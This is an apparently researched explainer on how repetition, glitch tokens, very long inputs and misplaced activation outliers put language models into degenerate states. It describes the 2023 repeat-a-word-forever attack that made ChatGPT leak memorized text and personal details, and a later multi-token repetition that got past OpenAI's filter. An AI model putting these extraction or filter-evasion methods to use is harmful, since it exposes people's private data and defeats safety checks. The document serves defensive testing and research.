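# Degenerate internal states as an attack surface for language models

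## Background: tokens, hidden states and safety training

A large language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers fit the program's numerical weights to trillions of words of ordinary writing, then train it further to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. Some inputs look almost nothing like that writing, such as one word repeated thousands of times or a vocabulary entry that hardly ever occurred in the training text. Such inputs can push the numbers inside the model so far outside their usual range that its normal processing fails. This is a degenerate internal state, in which the model may produce unrelated text or comply with a request it would normally decline.

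### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. One example is OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. It has 32 layers, a vocabulary of 100,352 entries and internal vectors of 4,096 numbers each, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026).

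A tokenizer cuts the sentence "The kettle is hot" into tokens, perhaps "The", "ket", "tle", "is" and "hot", and replaces each with its number in the vocabulary. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from very small units and repeatedly merges neighbouring pairs according to a fixed list of rules. Land and Bartolo (2024) point out in *Fishing for Magikarp* that developers derive these rules in a separate step, usually from a smaller dataset than the one used to train the model. A vocabulary can therefore contain entries that almost never appear in the model's training text.

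Each token number then selects one row of a large table, the embedding matrix. In OLMo 2 7B that table holds about 411 million numbers. The five selected rows are the first hidden states, one vector per token position, which the 32 layers then modify. Every layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward step, which works on each position alone. Both steps add their result to the hidden state instead of replacing it. So a very large contribution from an early layer stays in the vector that every later layer receives, unless something cancels it. The usual measure of such a contribution is the norm, the length of the vector.

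Attention is a weighted average. From each hidden state the model computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$ by multiplying with three learned matrices. The output at position $i$ is

$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}\right)}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in a query. The fraction on the right is the softmax function, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A layer runs many such averages side by side (32 in OLMo 2 7B), each with its own matrices; these are the attention heads.

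Softmax weights must sum to one, so an attention head has to assign all its weight even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. In many models the spare weight goes to the first token, which makes that position an attention sink. Softmax also gives every token some weight, so many irrelevant tokens can together outweigh a relevant one. If one token's score is 5 higher than all the others, it gets 60% of the weight among 100 tokens but about 0.15% among 100,000.

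The condition $j\le i$ in the formula is the causal mask. It restricts each position to itself and earlier positions, so "tle" can draw on "The" and "ket" but not on "hot". The first token can attend only to itself, so that attention weight is exactly one.

The feed-forward step consists of thousands of neurons, 11,008 per layer in OLMo 2 7B. Each neuron computes one number from the hidden state, scales a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the hidden state. A single neuron with a large enough output can raise the hidden state's norm at one position. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's hidden state into a score for each vocabulary entry, and another softmax turns the scores into next-token probabilities. The software samples one token, appends it to the text and runs the process again, so a bad token becomes part of the input for every token after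 it.

Apart from the mask, none of this encodes word order. Most models add it with rotary position encoding (RoPE), which splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) gives the angle per position for pair $\ell$ as $b^{-2\ell/d}$, with a constant base $b$, so some pairs rotate quickly and others very slowly. When the model multiplies a query at position $m$ with a key at position $n$, the two rotations partly cancel, and position affects the result only through the distance $m-n$. Rotation also leaves a vector's length unchanged, as *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) notes, and RoPE does not change the values. RoPE therefore gives the model no direct signal that a token is in position one, and the model has to infer this from the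 side effects of the causal mask.

Many models also place a fixed marker, the beginning-of-sequence (BoS) token, before the text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, trained small models of about 120 million parameters with this marker always in first place, then removed it at test time. The prediction loss on ordinary text rose from 2.69 to 7.56, which is equivalent to going from a choice among roughly 15 equally likely tokens to a choice among roughly 1,900. Models trained without a fixed marker showed no such increase.

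Recent models depart from this textbook design. According to *ArchSpace* (2026), Olmo 3 restricts three out of every four layers to a sliding window of 4,096 tokens, while Qwen3.5 puts three Gated DeltaNet layers before each full-attention layer. The most relevant studies of repetition failures used Llama 2 and models of similar design, so their findings may not carry over unchanged to these newer models.

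### Pretraining and safety training

Pretraining adjusts all the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in a huge body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents this process in unusual detail. The models first trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic documents and code, in windows of 8,192 tokens, and then on another 100 billion tokens at the same window length. A short stage on long documents then extended their context to about 65,000 tokens. For the 7B model this stage used 50 billion tokens, so very long inputs made up a small part of its training.

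Safety training comes later and teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and keep to its role as an assistant. It usually has two parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce good answers, some of them refusals, to sample requests. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers to the same request. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes a typical recipe, in which developers sample several of the model's own answers to a harmful request and, where these include both a refusal and an unsafe reply, mark the refusal as preferred.

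*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts all training after the base model at 45 billion tokens for the Olmo 3 family, about 1/130 of the 5.93 trillion used in the first pretraining stage. About 5% of the fine-tuning prompts that Ettinger and colleagues list for their Instruct models (110,295 of 2,152,112) come from the three safety datasets. Safety data makes up about 10% of the preference data.

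Safety datasets are small partly because their examples take more work to produce. Web text already contains the next token the model must predict, whereas a safety example needs a harmful request and a suitable reply. Adding safety data can also lower general performance. When Ettinger and colleagues added different kinds of data to a base mix, the safety addition gave the lowest average on general benchmarks, 27.0 compared with 29.0 for the base mix alone. The balance between refusals and ordinary answers also matters. *How I Aligned Your Model* mixed in general requests because its data would otherwise have paired short task requests almost only with refusals.

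Safety training also covers a narrower range of inputs. Its examples are mostly coherent requests in a chat format, and even the adversarial ones are written to make sense. The Olmo 3 list has no category for random tokens or endless repetition. Refusals may still work on such inputs, since trained behaviour often extends well beyond its examples, but how far it extends here needs to be tested.

Some researchers are moving part of this work into pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) inserts regular safety reflections during pretraining, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) begins to instil the assistant's character then. Both still fine-tune on safety examples afterwards, so the division into two phases still describes common practice fairly well.

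### What counts as a degenerate state

A degenerate internal state is a pattern of activations far outside those that ordinary text produces, in which the model's normal processing fails. Both conditions are necessary, because many healthy models have a very large hidden-state norm at the BoS token, and models also make mistakes in ordinary states. There is no agreed threshold for "far outside", so a tester has to set one by first measuring activations on ordinary text.

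Repetition is the best-understood way to put a model into such a state. Suppose a prompt ends in a very long run of one word. Every copy starts with the same embedding and therefore has the same value vector $v$ in the first attention layer, and any weighted average of copies of $v$ is $v$. As the run grows, the attention weight on the rest of the prompt shrinks towards zero, so the layer's output at a late copy approaches its output for that word alone at the start of a text. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) prove this convergence in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*. Later layers then process the late copy as though it were the first word of the text.

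A single glitch token can be enough to put a model into a degenerate internal state. Glitch tokens are vocabulary entries that the model cannot handle correctly, often because they were rare or absent in training. Training changes a row of the embedding matrix mainly when its token appears in the input, so the row for an absent token stays near its starting value or decays towards zero. The token's hidden state therefore starts as a vector that the layers never learned to process.

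An extremely long input can put a model in a degenerate state even if every word is ordinary. The distances between tokens exceed those common in training, and attention spreads thinly over more and more positions. Barbero and colleagues call the result over-mixing, in which the hidden states of different tokens blend together until the model can no longer distinguish them properly.

The remaining route involves outlier activation values. Healthy models rely on a few massive activations, which *BOS Summary* (2026) connects to attention sinks. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) likewise reports a very large hidden-state norm at the first token. These values are useful in their usual place but cause problems when they appear at other positions or are missing from the first, for example because someone edits the activations directly or the serving software omits the BoS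 token.

These mechanisms differ but share a symptom, abnormal activations along with failed processing. Two of them overlap in Llama 2, where Yona and colleagues found that long repetitions activate the same neurons that give the first token its large norm, so repetition can directly cause misplaced outliers. It is not known whether glitch tokens and extreme length have anything deeper in common with these two. Until it is, a repair for one route is not evidence of protection against another.

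### How this differs from a jailbreak

Most jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get a model to break its rules, rely on the meaning of the text. A user can invent a fictional setting, claim some authority or break a harmful task into innocent-looking steps. The model processes the language normally, and its meaning leads to the wrong response. A degenerate state does not depend on persuasion, and the input that causes it may have little or no meaning.

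A drop in refusals does not by itself show that a model is in a degenerate state, because refusals may also drop in response to ordinary, meaningful context. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) starts from the finding that models acting as agents, with access to software tools, may comply with harmful requests that they would refuse in a chat, and it looks for the cause in the agent's context. A tester therefore has to look at the activations before calling the state degenerate.

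Meaningless filler around a clear request is an intermediate case. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) placed up to 200,000 random tokens before or after the description of an agent task. With the filler, GPT-4.1-nano refused harmful requests more often and Grok 4 Fast refused them less often, while both models got worse at harmless tasks. That looks more like general breakdown than persuasion. But the team used commercial interfaces and measured only the models' behaviour, so we don't know whether the hidden states were abnormal. The safest label is a long-context failure of unknown internal cause.

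### Harms, and who can bring them about

Repetition first drew attention as a way to leak training data, when Nasr and colleagues reported in 2023 that repeated words could make ChatGPT reveal memorized text. Yona and colleagues add an example from Pythia-12b, whose training data is public, but the output only paraphrased a web page from that data, which is weaker evidence than a verbatim copy. A second concern is weakened refusals. A third, less dramatic concern is wrong output, such as the garbled text that glitch tokens can produce, which may break software that depends on the answer.

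Wasted computation is easy to overlook. The computation required for full attention grows with the square of the input length, so an input ten times as long requires about a hundred times as many attention scores. A model stuck in a loop may also keep generating tokens until it reaches its output limit.

How much this matters depends on what an attacker can access. A user who can only send text cannot see the activations and usually cannot remove the BoS token. The service may also strip special tokens or cap the input length. Such a user can still send repetitive text if nobody filters it, or a glitch token that plain text can produce. The same limits apply to an outsider who plants text in a web page for an agent to read. Input filters and monitoring can provide real protection against both.

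Someone who holds the weights can change the model's computation. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass their hidden states through the same layers several times. When Ouro-1.4B-Thinking was limited to a single pass, it kept 96% of its ability to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, as measured from its internal state, but only 16% of its refusal gap, which measures how far it acted on that distinction. A person with this much control hardly needs a strange prompt and can delete any filter. Defenders also hold the weights of their own models, so they can edit neurons and record hidden states. But the behaviour they can cause by editing activations is weak evidence of what a user could cause by typing.

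Models can also enter degenerate states by accident. An agent's history can grow to hundreds of thousands of tokens over a long job, and a scraped document may contain a corrupted passage or a glitch token. Land and Bartolo warn about "deliberate or accidental" occurrences. Testing for accidents means estimating how often such inputs turn up in real traffic and what happens when they do. A low average rate of harm offers little protection against an attacker, who needs only one input that works reliably.

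## Recording normal activations and their outliers

Many healthy models have a few extremely large activations at the start of every text and break down without them. A detector that flags large activations would therefore flag every request. Before looking for abnormal activations, a tester has to record the model's activations on ordinary text at each layer and position.

### The outliers in healthy models

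*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is an early systematic account of activation outliers. It defines an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median at that layer. Very few values qualify, at most four of about 40,000 in the paper's short examples from Llama 2 7B.

| Model | Largest value | Second largest | Median | Where the massive values occur |
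|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 0.2 | First token; first full stop or newline |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,264 | 781 | 0.4 | First token |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7,100 | 5,296 | 0.3 | First token; punctuation; some words such as "and" and "of" |

Massive activations appear in the same few entries of the hidden state regardless of the input text. In Llama 2 7B these are entries 1415 and 2533, which abruptly reach their full size in layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30 and then shrink.

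To test whether the model depends on these values, the team overwrote them at the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the computation run as usual. Setting four of them to zero in Llama 2 7B raised its perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely next tokens it is choosing between) to infinity and cut mean accuracy on five standard benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing the same number of mid-sized values did not hurt performance. When the team instead set the massive values to their average over 100 texts, accuracy stayed at 68.94%. The model therefore depends on these values but uses them as constants, which makes them easy for a defender to check.

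Attention sinks are just as common. Barbero and colleagues report that 80% of the attention heads in Llama 3.1 405B form strong sinks. They also report that the BoS token receives almost 80% of all attention in a typical prompt. These are different quantities, so anyone recording a baseline has to state which one they measured. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examined ten models that take both images and text as input. In most of those that use full attention throughout, a single text token received 62% to 77% of the attention from the user's question.

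Massive activations and sinks usually occur at the same token, and the link between them is normalization. Before each attention step, a typical model rescales the hidden state $h$, which has $d$ entries, to a fixed length:

$$\tilde h=\sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}$$

Suppose a token has two values of 2,622 and 1,547 and 4,094 values around 0.2. Its norm is about 3,044, so rescaling turns the two large values into about 55 and 33 and the others into about 0.004, which leaves almost nothing of the token's own content. Any token with this pattern therefore has nearly the same key, and an attention head can learn queries that match that key in every text.

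Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced this chain through Llama and Qwen models. They also placed each vocabulary entry first in the input of seven models, and over 98% of entries produced massive activations there. The exceptions were mostly rare characters whose embeddings, like those of many glitch tokens, had stayed close to their starting values.

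However, attention sinks and very large activations can each occur without much of the other. The same team trained a series of 7B models from scratch. In their standard model, 46% of heads were sinks and the largest activation was 3,818. One change to the normalization cut the largest activation to 92 but left 42% of heads as sinks. Computing the training loss only on positions from 1,024 onwards reduced sinks to 13% of heads and raised the largest activation to 38,470. A tester therefore needs to measure both.

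### Competing explanations of sinks

Knowing why sinks form helps with defence because the cause suggests which inputs could create a sink in the wrong place and what removing sinks might break.

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* traces attention sinks at least partly to the sum-to-one rule of softmax. In Llama 3 8B, the first token has a large norm but much smaller keys and values than other tokens, which fits the idea that a sink absorbs spare attention without adding much to the output. Sinks appeared during pretraining, once a model had trained effectively on enough data. They did not appear in models of up to a billion parameters whose attention weights could add up to any total. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) supports this with a proof for a toy task in which the model must act only when it meets a trigger. Softmax attention can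 do the task well only by forming a sink, while a version without the sum-to-one rule did it without one.

Barbero and colleagues argue that the attention sink limits over-mixing. They changed one word in a text, for example "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through Gemma 7B. The change spread much further through the other tokens when they removed the BoS token. This suggests that the sink limits mixing, though removing the token may disrupt the model in other ways too. They also describe a head that becomes active after an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the BoS token. That token's value vector is the smallest in the text, so attending to it changes the hidden state very little.

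Neither account explains sinks that appear later in a text and depend on its content. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) propose a mechanism for these in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, which they call "catch, tag, and release". Several tokens attend to the same sink, receive the same large component from it and carry that component into later layers as a label. In one head of Phi-3 Medium they found two sinks, and tokens still clustered by sink many layers later. They also compressed the model in several ways, and versions that had lost some of these sinks benefited less from worked examples in the prompt, but compressing a model by half also damages much else.

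*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of where the first-token sink comes from. A later token averages the value vectors of many tokens, which cancels differences between them. The average of 100 unrelated numbers, for example, varies only a tenth as much as a single one. The first token attends only to itself, so its values keep their full spread. A few feed-forward neurons respond to that spread and amplify it into massive activations, which normalization then turns into the sink.

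Li and colleagues tested this in Llama 2 7B by stopping one token near the start of a text from attending to anything before it. That token became a new sink. Exaggerating the token's deviation from the average value vector had the same effect, but increasing only its vector's norm at this early stage did not. The account also predicts that long repetition will create sinks, because averaging identical vectors doesn't cancel anything out.

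Older designs produce attention sinks through a different mechanism. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) finds a circuit that relies on learned query biases and absolute position embeddings, and concludes that no single mechanism explains all sinks. According to *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026), the point at which massive activations appear also varies by model: two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama.

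These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Most of them agree that softmax forces a head to put its attention somewhere, and that a first-token sink lets the head do very little. Li and colleagues explain why the sink lands on the first token, and Barbero and colleagues explain why a model benefits from it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the earlier accounts are right about the first token, and offer their own for sinks on later tokens.

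How often a sink carries information is still an open question. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of sink in image models. Some had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length and contributed almost nothing, while others had ordinary value vectors and sent the same update to many positions. The proportions may differ in language models, but recording value norms takes little compute and would help to tell the two kinds apart.

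### Taking the baseline

The recording has to use the same weights, chat template, BoS setting and number format that users will get, because small differences move the outliers. When Sun, Chen and colleagues added a BoS token to Mixtral's input, some massive activations moved onto it. In the chat-tuned version of Mixtral, the massive activations on the newline token disappeared. Figures published for a base model are therefore only a rough guide to its chat version.

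**Reference texts.** Sun, Chen and colleagues used 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens from RedPajama, an open collection of pretraining text. Those 409,600 token positions are enough to locate the outliers, but they include only 100 first tokens, which is too few for setting limits. A defender should collect several thousand texts that resemble real traffic, including chats, code, tool output, long documents and every language the service supports. Some should be harmless but odd, such as tables, server logs and lists of nearly identical lines. Otherwise, a spreadsheet that a customer pastes in may look like an attack. It also makes sense to hold back part of the collection to check the limits.

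The first pass should cover every layer, since the outliers start and stop at different depths. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that they start in layer 2 and end in layer 31 of 32 in Llama 2 7B, and start in layer 7 and end in layers 35 and 36 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. Later passes can cover just a few layers, provided they include some from before the outliers start, some from the middle and some from the end. They should also include the layers just before a sink, because *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) reports that hidden states reorganize over roughly two or three layers before the sink appears. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace the massive activations to one entry in the input of a single feed-forward step. The massive values follow when that entry passes a certain level, so it would be useful to record and would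 take little extra work.

Sensible groups for recording activations are the BoS token, the first token after it, the markers of the chat template, the first full stop or newline, and all other tokens in bands of increasing distance from the start. Grouping tokens by position alone isn't enough because in Llama 2 7B the first full stop carries massive activations, and it can appear almost anywhere in the text.

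A fixed BoS token is the easiest group to handle. The causal mask stops it from attending to any other token, so its hidden state at each layer is the same for every text, apart from rounding. If it changes by more than that, something is wrong with the weights, the template or the serving software.

**Statistics.** For each group and layer, the tester records the norm, the largest value and the share of attention received:

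$$\|h\|=\sqrt{\sum_k h_k^2},\qquad m=\max_k|h_k|,\qquad s_j=\frac{1}{T-j}\sum_{i=j+1}^{T}\alpha_{ij}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state at one position, $T$ is the number of tokens, and $s_j$ is the average attention weight that later tokens give to position $j$ in one head. Recording which entry of $h$ holds the largest value is useful, because even a value of the usual size is abnormal if it appears in an unusual entry. Li and colleagues divide the largest magnitude by the mean magnitude, which distinguishes a single spike from a vector whose entries are all large. For the first token in layer 2 of Llama 2 7B, this ratio was about 263 after normalization.

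Attention shares are comparable only between texts of similar length, because a longer text divides the same total among more tokens. A text of 4,096 tokens produces about 17 billion attention weights in Llama 2 7B, half of them zero because of the causal mask, so the recording software should keep running totals and discard the individual weights. A common summary is the sink rate, the proportion of heads that give the first token more than 0.3 of their attention on average. It works well for comparing two versions of a model, but it doesn't show which heads have changed.

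For each group, the tester then records the median, as well as high and low percentiles. The low percentiles help detect missing spikes, which can be as serious as misplaced ones.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A tester records the norms at a middle layer for 1,000 texts of 500 tokens each. The BoS token has a norm of 900 in every text, and every other token falls between 20 and 80. This imaginary model has no outliers at full stops. A single limit of 100 for all positions would flag every BoS token, and therefore every text, even though it is above the norm of every other token.

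Taking the limit from the pooled data fails in the other direction. The BoS tokens make up 0.2% of the 500,000 positions, so the 99.9th percentile of all norms is 900. An alarm set there would miss a norm of 700 in the middle of a text, nearly nine times the highest normal value for that position. Separate limits avoid both problems:

| Case | Norm | One limit of 100 | One limit of 900 | BoS 880 to 920, others below 100 |
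|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoS token, ordinary text | 900 | Flagged | Passed | Passed |
| 300th token, ordinary text | 40 | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| 300th token, misplaced spike | 700 | Flagged | Passed | Flagged |
| BoS token, spike missing | 40 | Passed | Passed | Flagged |

### Designs that change the baseline

Some newer models give their heads another way to contribute nothing. In gated attention, the model multiplies each head's output $o_i$ by numbers between zero and one, which it computes from the current token's hidden state:

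$$o_i'=\sigma(W_g h_i)\odot o_i$$

Here $W_g$ is a learned matrix, $\sigma$ maps each number to between zero and one, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A gate near zero suppresses the head's output, which reduces the need for a sink. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) tested this in a model with 15 billion parameters. The first token's share of attention fell from 0.467 to 0.048, the largest activation (averaged over layers) fell from 1,053 to 94, and prediction improved slightly.

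To suppress attention sinks substantially, a gate has to respond to the text. In experiments by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, gates computed from the hidden state cut the share of sink heads from 46% to 4.5%, but gates with fixed settings left it at about 42%. It was still unclear in November 2026 why gating suppresses sinks, according to *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026).

Current models with gated attention include Qwen3-Next, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Qwen3.5, according to *Gated Attention*, an entry in Sebastian Raschka's online gallery of model designs. The code of MaxText, an open-source library for language models, describes Qwen3.5's gated layer as identical to the one in Qwen3-Next. Qwen3.5 also has Gated DeltaNet layers, which compress the earlier text into a running state and have no softmax weights. A tester can therefore record norms in every layer but attention shares only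 in the full-attention layers.

Another design adds a learned number $b$ to the denominator of the softmax in each head. With $z_{ij}$ as the score between positions $i$ and $j$, the weights become

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(z_{ij})}{\exp(b)+\sum_{m\le i}\exp(z_{im})}$$

The weights on real tokens can now add up to less than one. If ten tokens all score 0 and $b$ is 5, the tokens receive only about 6% of the weight in total, and the rest goes to the learned term, which adds nothing to the output. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows that this amounts to a gate on the head's output. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models work this way, and *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026) reports a learned sink in DeepSeek-V4. For these models, the weight on the learned term belongs in the baseline too.

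A model with a learned sink term can still use the first token as an attention sink. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that MiniMax tried a sink term in the style of gpt-oss, but the first token still drew a large share of the attention in several heads. The term did not clearly improve prediction either, and MiniMax left it out of its final recipe. Massive activations can also persist. When Sun, Chen and colleagues gave a small GPT-2 an extra attention target whose key and value were fixed at zero, the massive activations remained. They disappeared only when the model could learn that key and value.

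The mix of layer types also affects the measurements. Gemma 4 has only seven or eight full-attention layers, and *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* found that its text sink took only 10% to 22% of the question's attention. Absolute sizes vary even more between models, so a limit copied from one model can be useless for another. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that activations in Gemma 3 exceeded 65,536, roughly the largest number that the 16-bit format float16 can hold, and turned into infinities.

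### What outliers offer an attacker

A text-only attacker can do very little with an outlier in its usual place, because nothing a user types can alter the hidden state of a fixed BoS token. The attacker would have to produce a spike at another position. Long repetition can do this in some models, and *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports that repeated tokens change the sink pattern significantly.

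The attacker's gain is much less certain. The worst damage in these experiments came from zeroing four values, which requires direct access to the activations. The resulting model could barely predict text, so it would be little help with a harmful request. The outlier experiments described here measured prediction, benchmark accuracy and attention patterns. None isolated an effect on refusals, so they don't show whether a misplaced or missing spike makes a model more likely to comply. Deliberate tampering with the weights could also alter the outliers, so defenders should verify that they are serving the weights they tested.

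Outliers can also cause errors in a more ordinary way, through quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits to save memory and time. A single huge value can make the rounding too coarse for all the others. Suppose the serving software stores one layer's activations from Llama 2 7B as 8-bit integers with a common scale. With 127 steps between zero and the largest value, 2,622, each step is about 20.6, and every value below about 10.3 rounds to zero. In the recordings by Sun, Chen and colleagues, the hundredth-largest value was 10.6, so all but about a hundred of some 40,000 values would become zero.

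Sun, Canziani and colleagues list several known remedies for the errors that outliers cause in quantization, such as giving each token its own scale, storing the outlier entries more precisely and transforming the vector so that no single entry dominates. Some methods set their scales in advance from sample texts, which assumes that outliers will appear in the same places as in the samples. This suggests that a spike in an unexpected place could do more harm in a quantized model than in the original. A tester with both versions can check this inference directly.

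A test of whether outliers affect refusals after quantization can compare three versions of the model: the original, a quantized version that protects the outliers, and a quantized version that doesn't. The two quantized versions should match as closely as possible on ordinary accuracy, and all three should get the same harmful and harmless requests. If refusals of harmful requests fall only in the unprotected version, outliers are a likely cause. Comparing refusal rates before and after quantization isn't enough to show this, because rounding affects the whole model and refusals might change for other reasons. For a deployed service, the refusal rate should be measured on the quantized model that users reach, regardless of the cause.

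## Testing what repeated words do to a chat model

Long repetition takes less skill and access than any other way to put a model into a degenerate internal state, since anyone can paste the same word a thousand times. In April 2023, engineers at Dropbox noticed that repeated character sequences could make OpenAI's models ignore their instructions. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) describes this discovery and attributes the effect to repeated tokens. At the time of the discovery, nobody had recognized that some of the strange output was training data.

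Milad Nasr of Google DeepMind noticed similar behaviour on 11 July 2023, while working on an unrelated paper. According to *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, his team's account, they understood it only on 31 July, when they found long stretches of ChatGPT's output in The Pile, a public collection of training text. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, after the standard 90-day disclosure period.

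### The 2023 experiment

At first, ChatGPT seemed to leak almost none of its training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia, a method that works well on models without chat training. Only 0.02% of the 50 million tokens it generated belonged to passages copied from known web text, compared with 0.85% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which OpenAI had not tuned for conversation.

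The team then asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It repeated the word several hundred times and then switched to unrelated text, a failure known as repeated-token divergence. Much of that text was nonsense, but some was copied exactly from existing web pages. Copied passages made up about 3% of all output tokens, 150 times the rate with the Wikipedia snippets.

The team recovered over 10,000 unique passages with $200 worth of queries. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the paper, reports 27,171 for the same amount. The longest passage had more than 4,000 characters, and over 93% of the passages came up only once. The recovered text included whole poems, an exact bitcoin address and the personal details of dozens of people. In the 2023 version, 16.9% of the outputs tested contained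 memorized personal information. The revision counts only phone numbers and email addresses, which appeared in 9.5% of 15,309 divergent outputs.

Repeating one common single-token English word brought out training data 164 times as often as repeating another. Multi-token words never caused divergence in these tests, because ChatGPT either kept repeating them or declined to continue.

OpenAI published the Instruct model's token probabilities, which allowed a closer look at the effect. After about 250 repeats of a single-token word, the probability of another repeat fell from 90% to below 0.1%. For words of two or three tokens, the probability stayed above 99% even after several thousand repeats. Nasr and colleagues could not explain the difference, but they suspected that a long run of one token acts like the marker between documents in pretraining, after which a model starts a new text. Yona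 and colleagues later traced the mechanism in Llama 2.

### Checking that output is training data

OpenAI does not publish its training data, so the team built a substitute by merging four large public training collections into 9 terabytes of text. They indexed it with a suffix array, a sorted list of every position in the text. To find a passage, the software checks the middle of the list, keeps the half that could contain the passage and repeats. Searching 9 trillion characters this way takes about 43 steps.

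A passage counted as memorized if at least 50 consecutive tokens, or about 38 words, appeared word for word in the collection. To choose that minimum, the team took news articles written after the collections were made and checked how much they overlapped with the collections by chance. Apart from direct quotations, no overlap was longer than 25 tokens, and the team doubled that figure to be safe. They also discarded monotonous output, such as blank space or lists of numbers, because it could match without being memorized.

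This count is a lower bound on the leak. The collection lacks some of the pages that OpenAI used and any licensed or private material. One changed word can prevent a match, and passages shorter than the minimum length don't count. To estimate what this method missed, Nasr and colleagues searched Google by hand for 494 outputs. They found 150 on the web, compared with 70 in their collection, so the automatic check had missed more than half. Google doesn't index private data either, so 150 may also be too low. The count also covers only the output they collected, and a larger budget would have produced more.

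A match can also suggest memorization where there was none. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) examines a procedure that had made Llama 2 13B reproduce a famous sports quotation. The same procedure also made the model produce a statement from the 2026 NBA Finals, which it cannot have seen in training. The paper recommends repeating any such test on comparable text from outside the training data. The objection is strongest where a tester steers the model towards a chosen text. In the repetition experiment, the prompt contained little more than one word, so it could hardly have supplied a 4,000-character passage. Some of the experiment's matches are less convincing, such as an alphabetical list of countries, which a model could write without having memorized any particular page.

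### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI's most visible response was to block the request. The news site 404 Media reported in *Google Researchers’ Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* that when it tried the prompt, ChatGPT said the request was denied. Shortly afterwards, the site's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’* reported that ChatGPT now flagged such requests as violations of its terms of service and content policy. Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation* pointed out that the terms did not explicitly prohibit them.

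OpenAI also began to reject developers' prompts that repeated a single token many times. In January 2024, Breitenbach and Wood found that the filter did not block repeated strings of two tokens. GPT-3.5 responded to one with text from a software manual, and GPT-4 responded to another with a passage from the Book of Genesis. They reported this on 24 January. OpenAI confirmed both findings as training-data extraction vulnerabilities, and by 29 January its filter also blocked repeated strings of several tokens.

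These two cases are weaker evidence of leakage than the 2023 results. Four sentences from the manual matched by 11, 43, 21 and 37 tokens, each below the 50-token minimum. The Genesis passage was close to one modern translation but not identical, and the Bible is among the most widely copied texts on the web. The cases are better evidence that divergence had survived the first filter. They also show that multi-token strings can cause divergence, at least when the prompt contains thousands of copies. Nasr and colleagues had mostly relied on the model to produce the copies, which may be why they never saw this.

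*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* explains the problem with such filters by distinguishing an exploit from a vulnerability. The exploit is the request to repeat a word, which a developer can block fairly easily. The vulnerabilities are that the model diverges and that it has memorized training data. Blocking the request fixes neither, so a different input may still make the model diverge and output training data.

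In one experiment, the team took the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered from ChatGPT and gave it the beginning of each. It completed the next 50 tokens correctly in only 3.5% of cases, compared with 75% for the Instruct model. A standard memorization test on the chat model would therefore have missed nearly all of this text.

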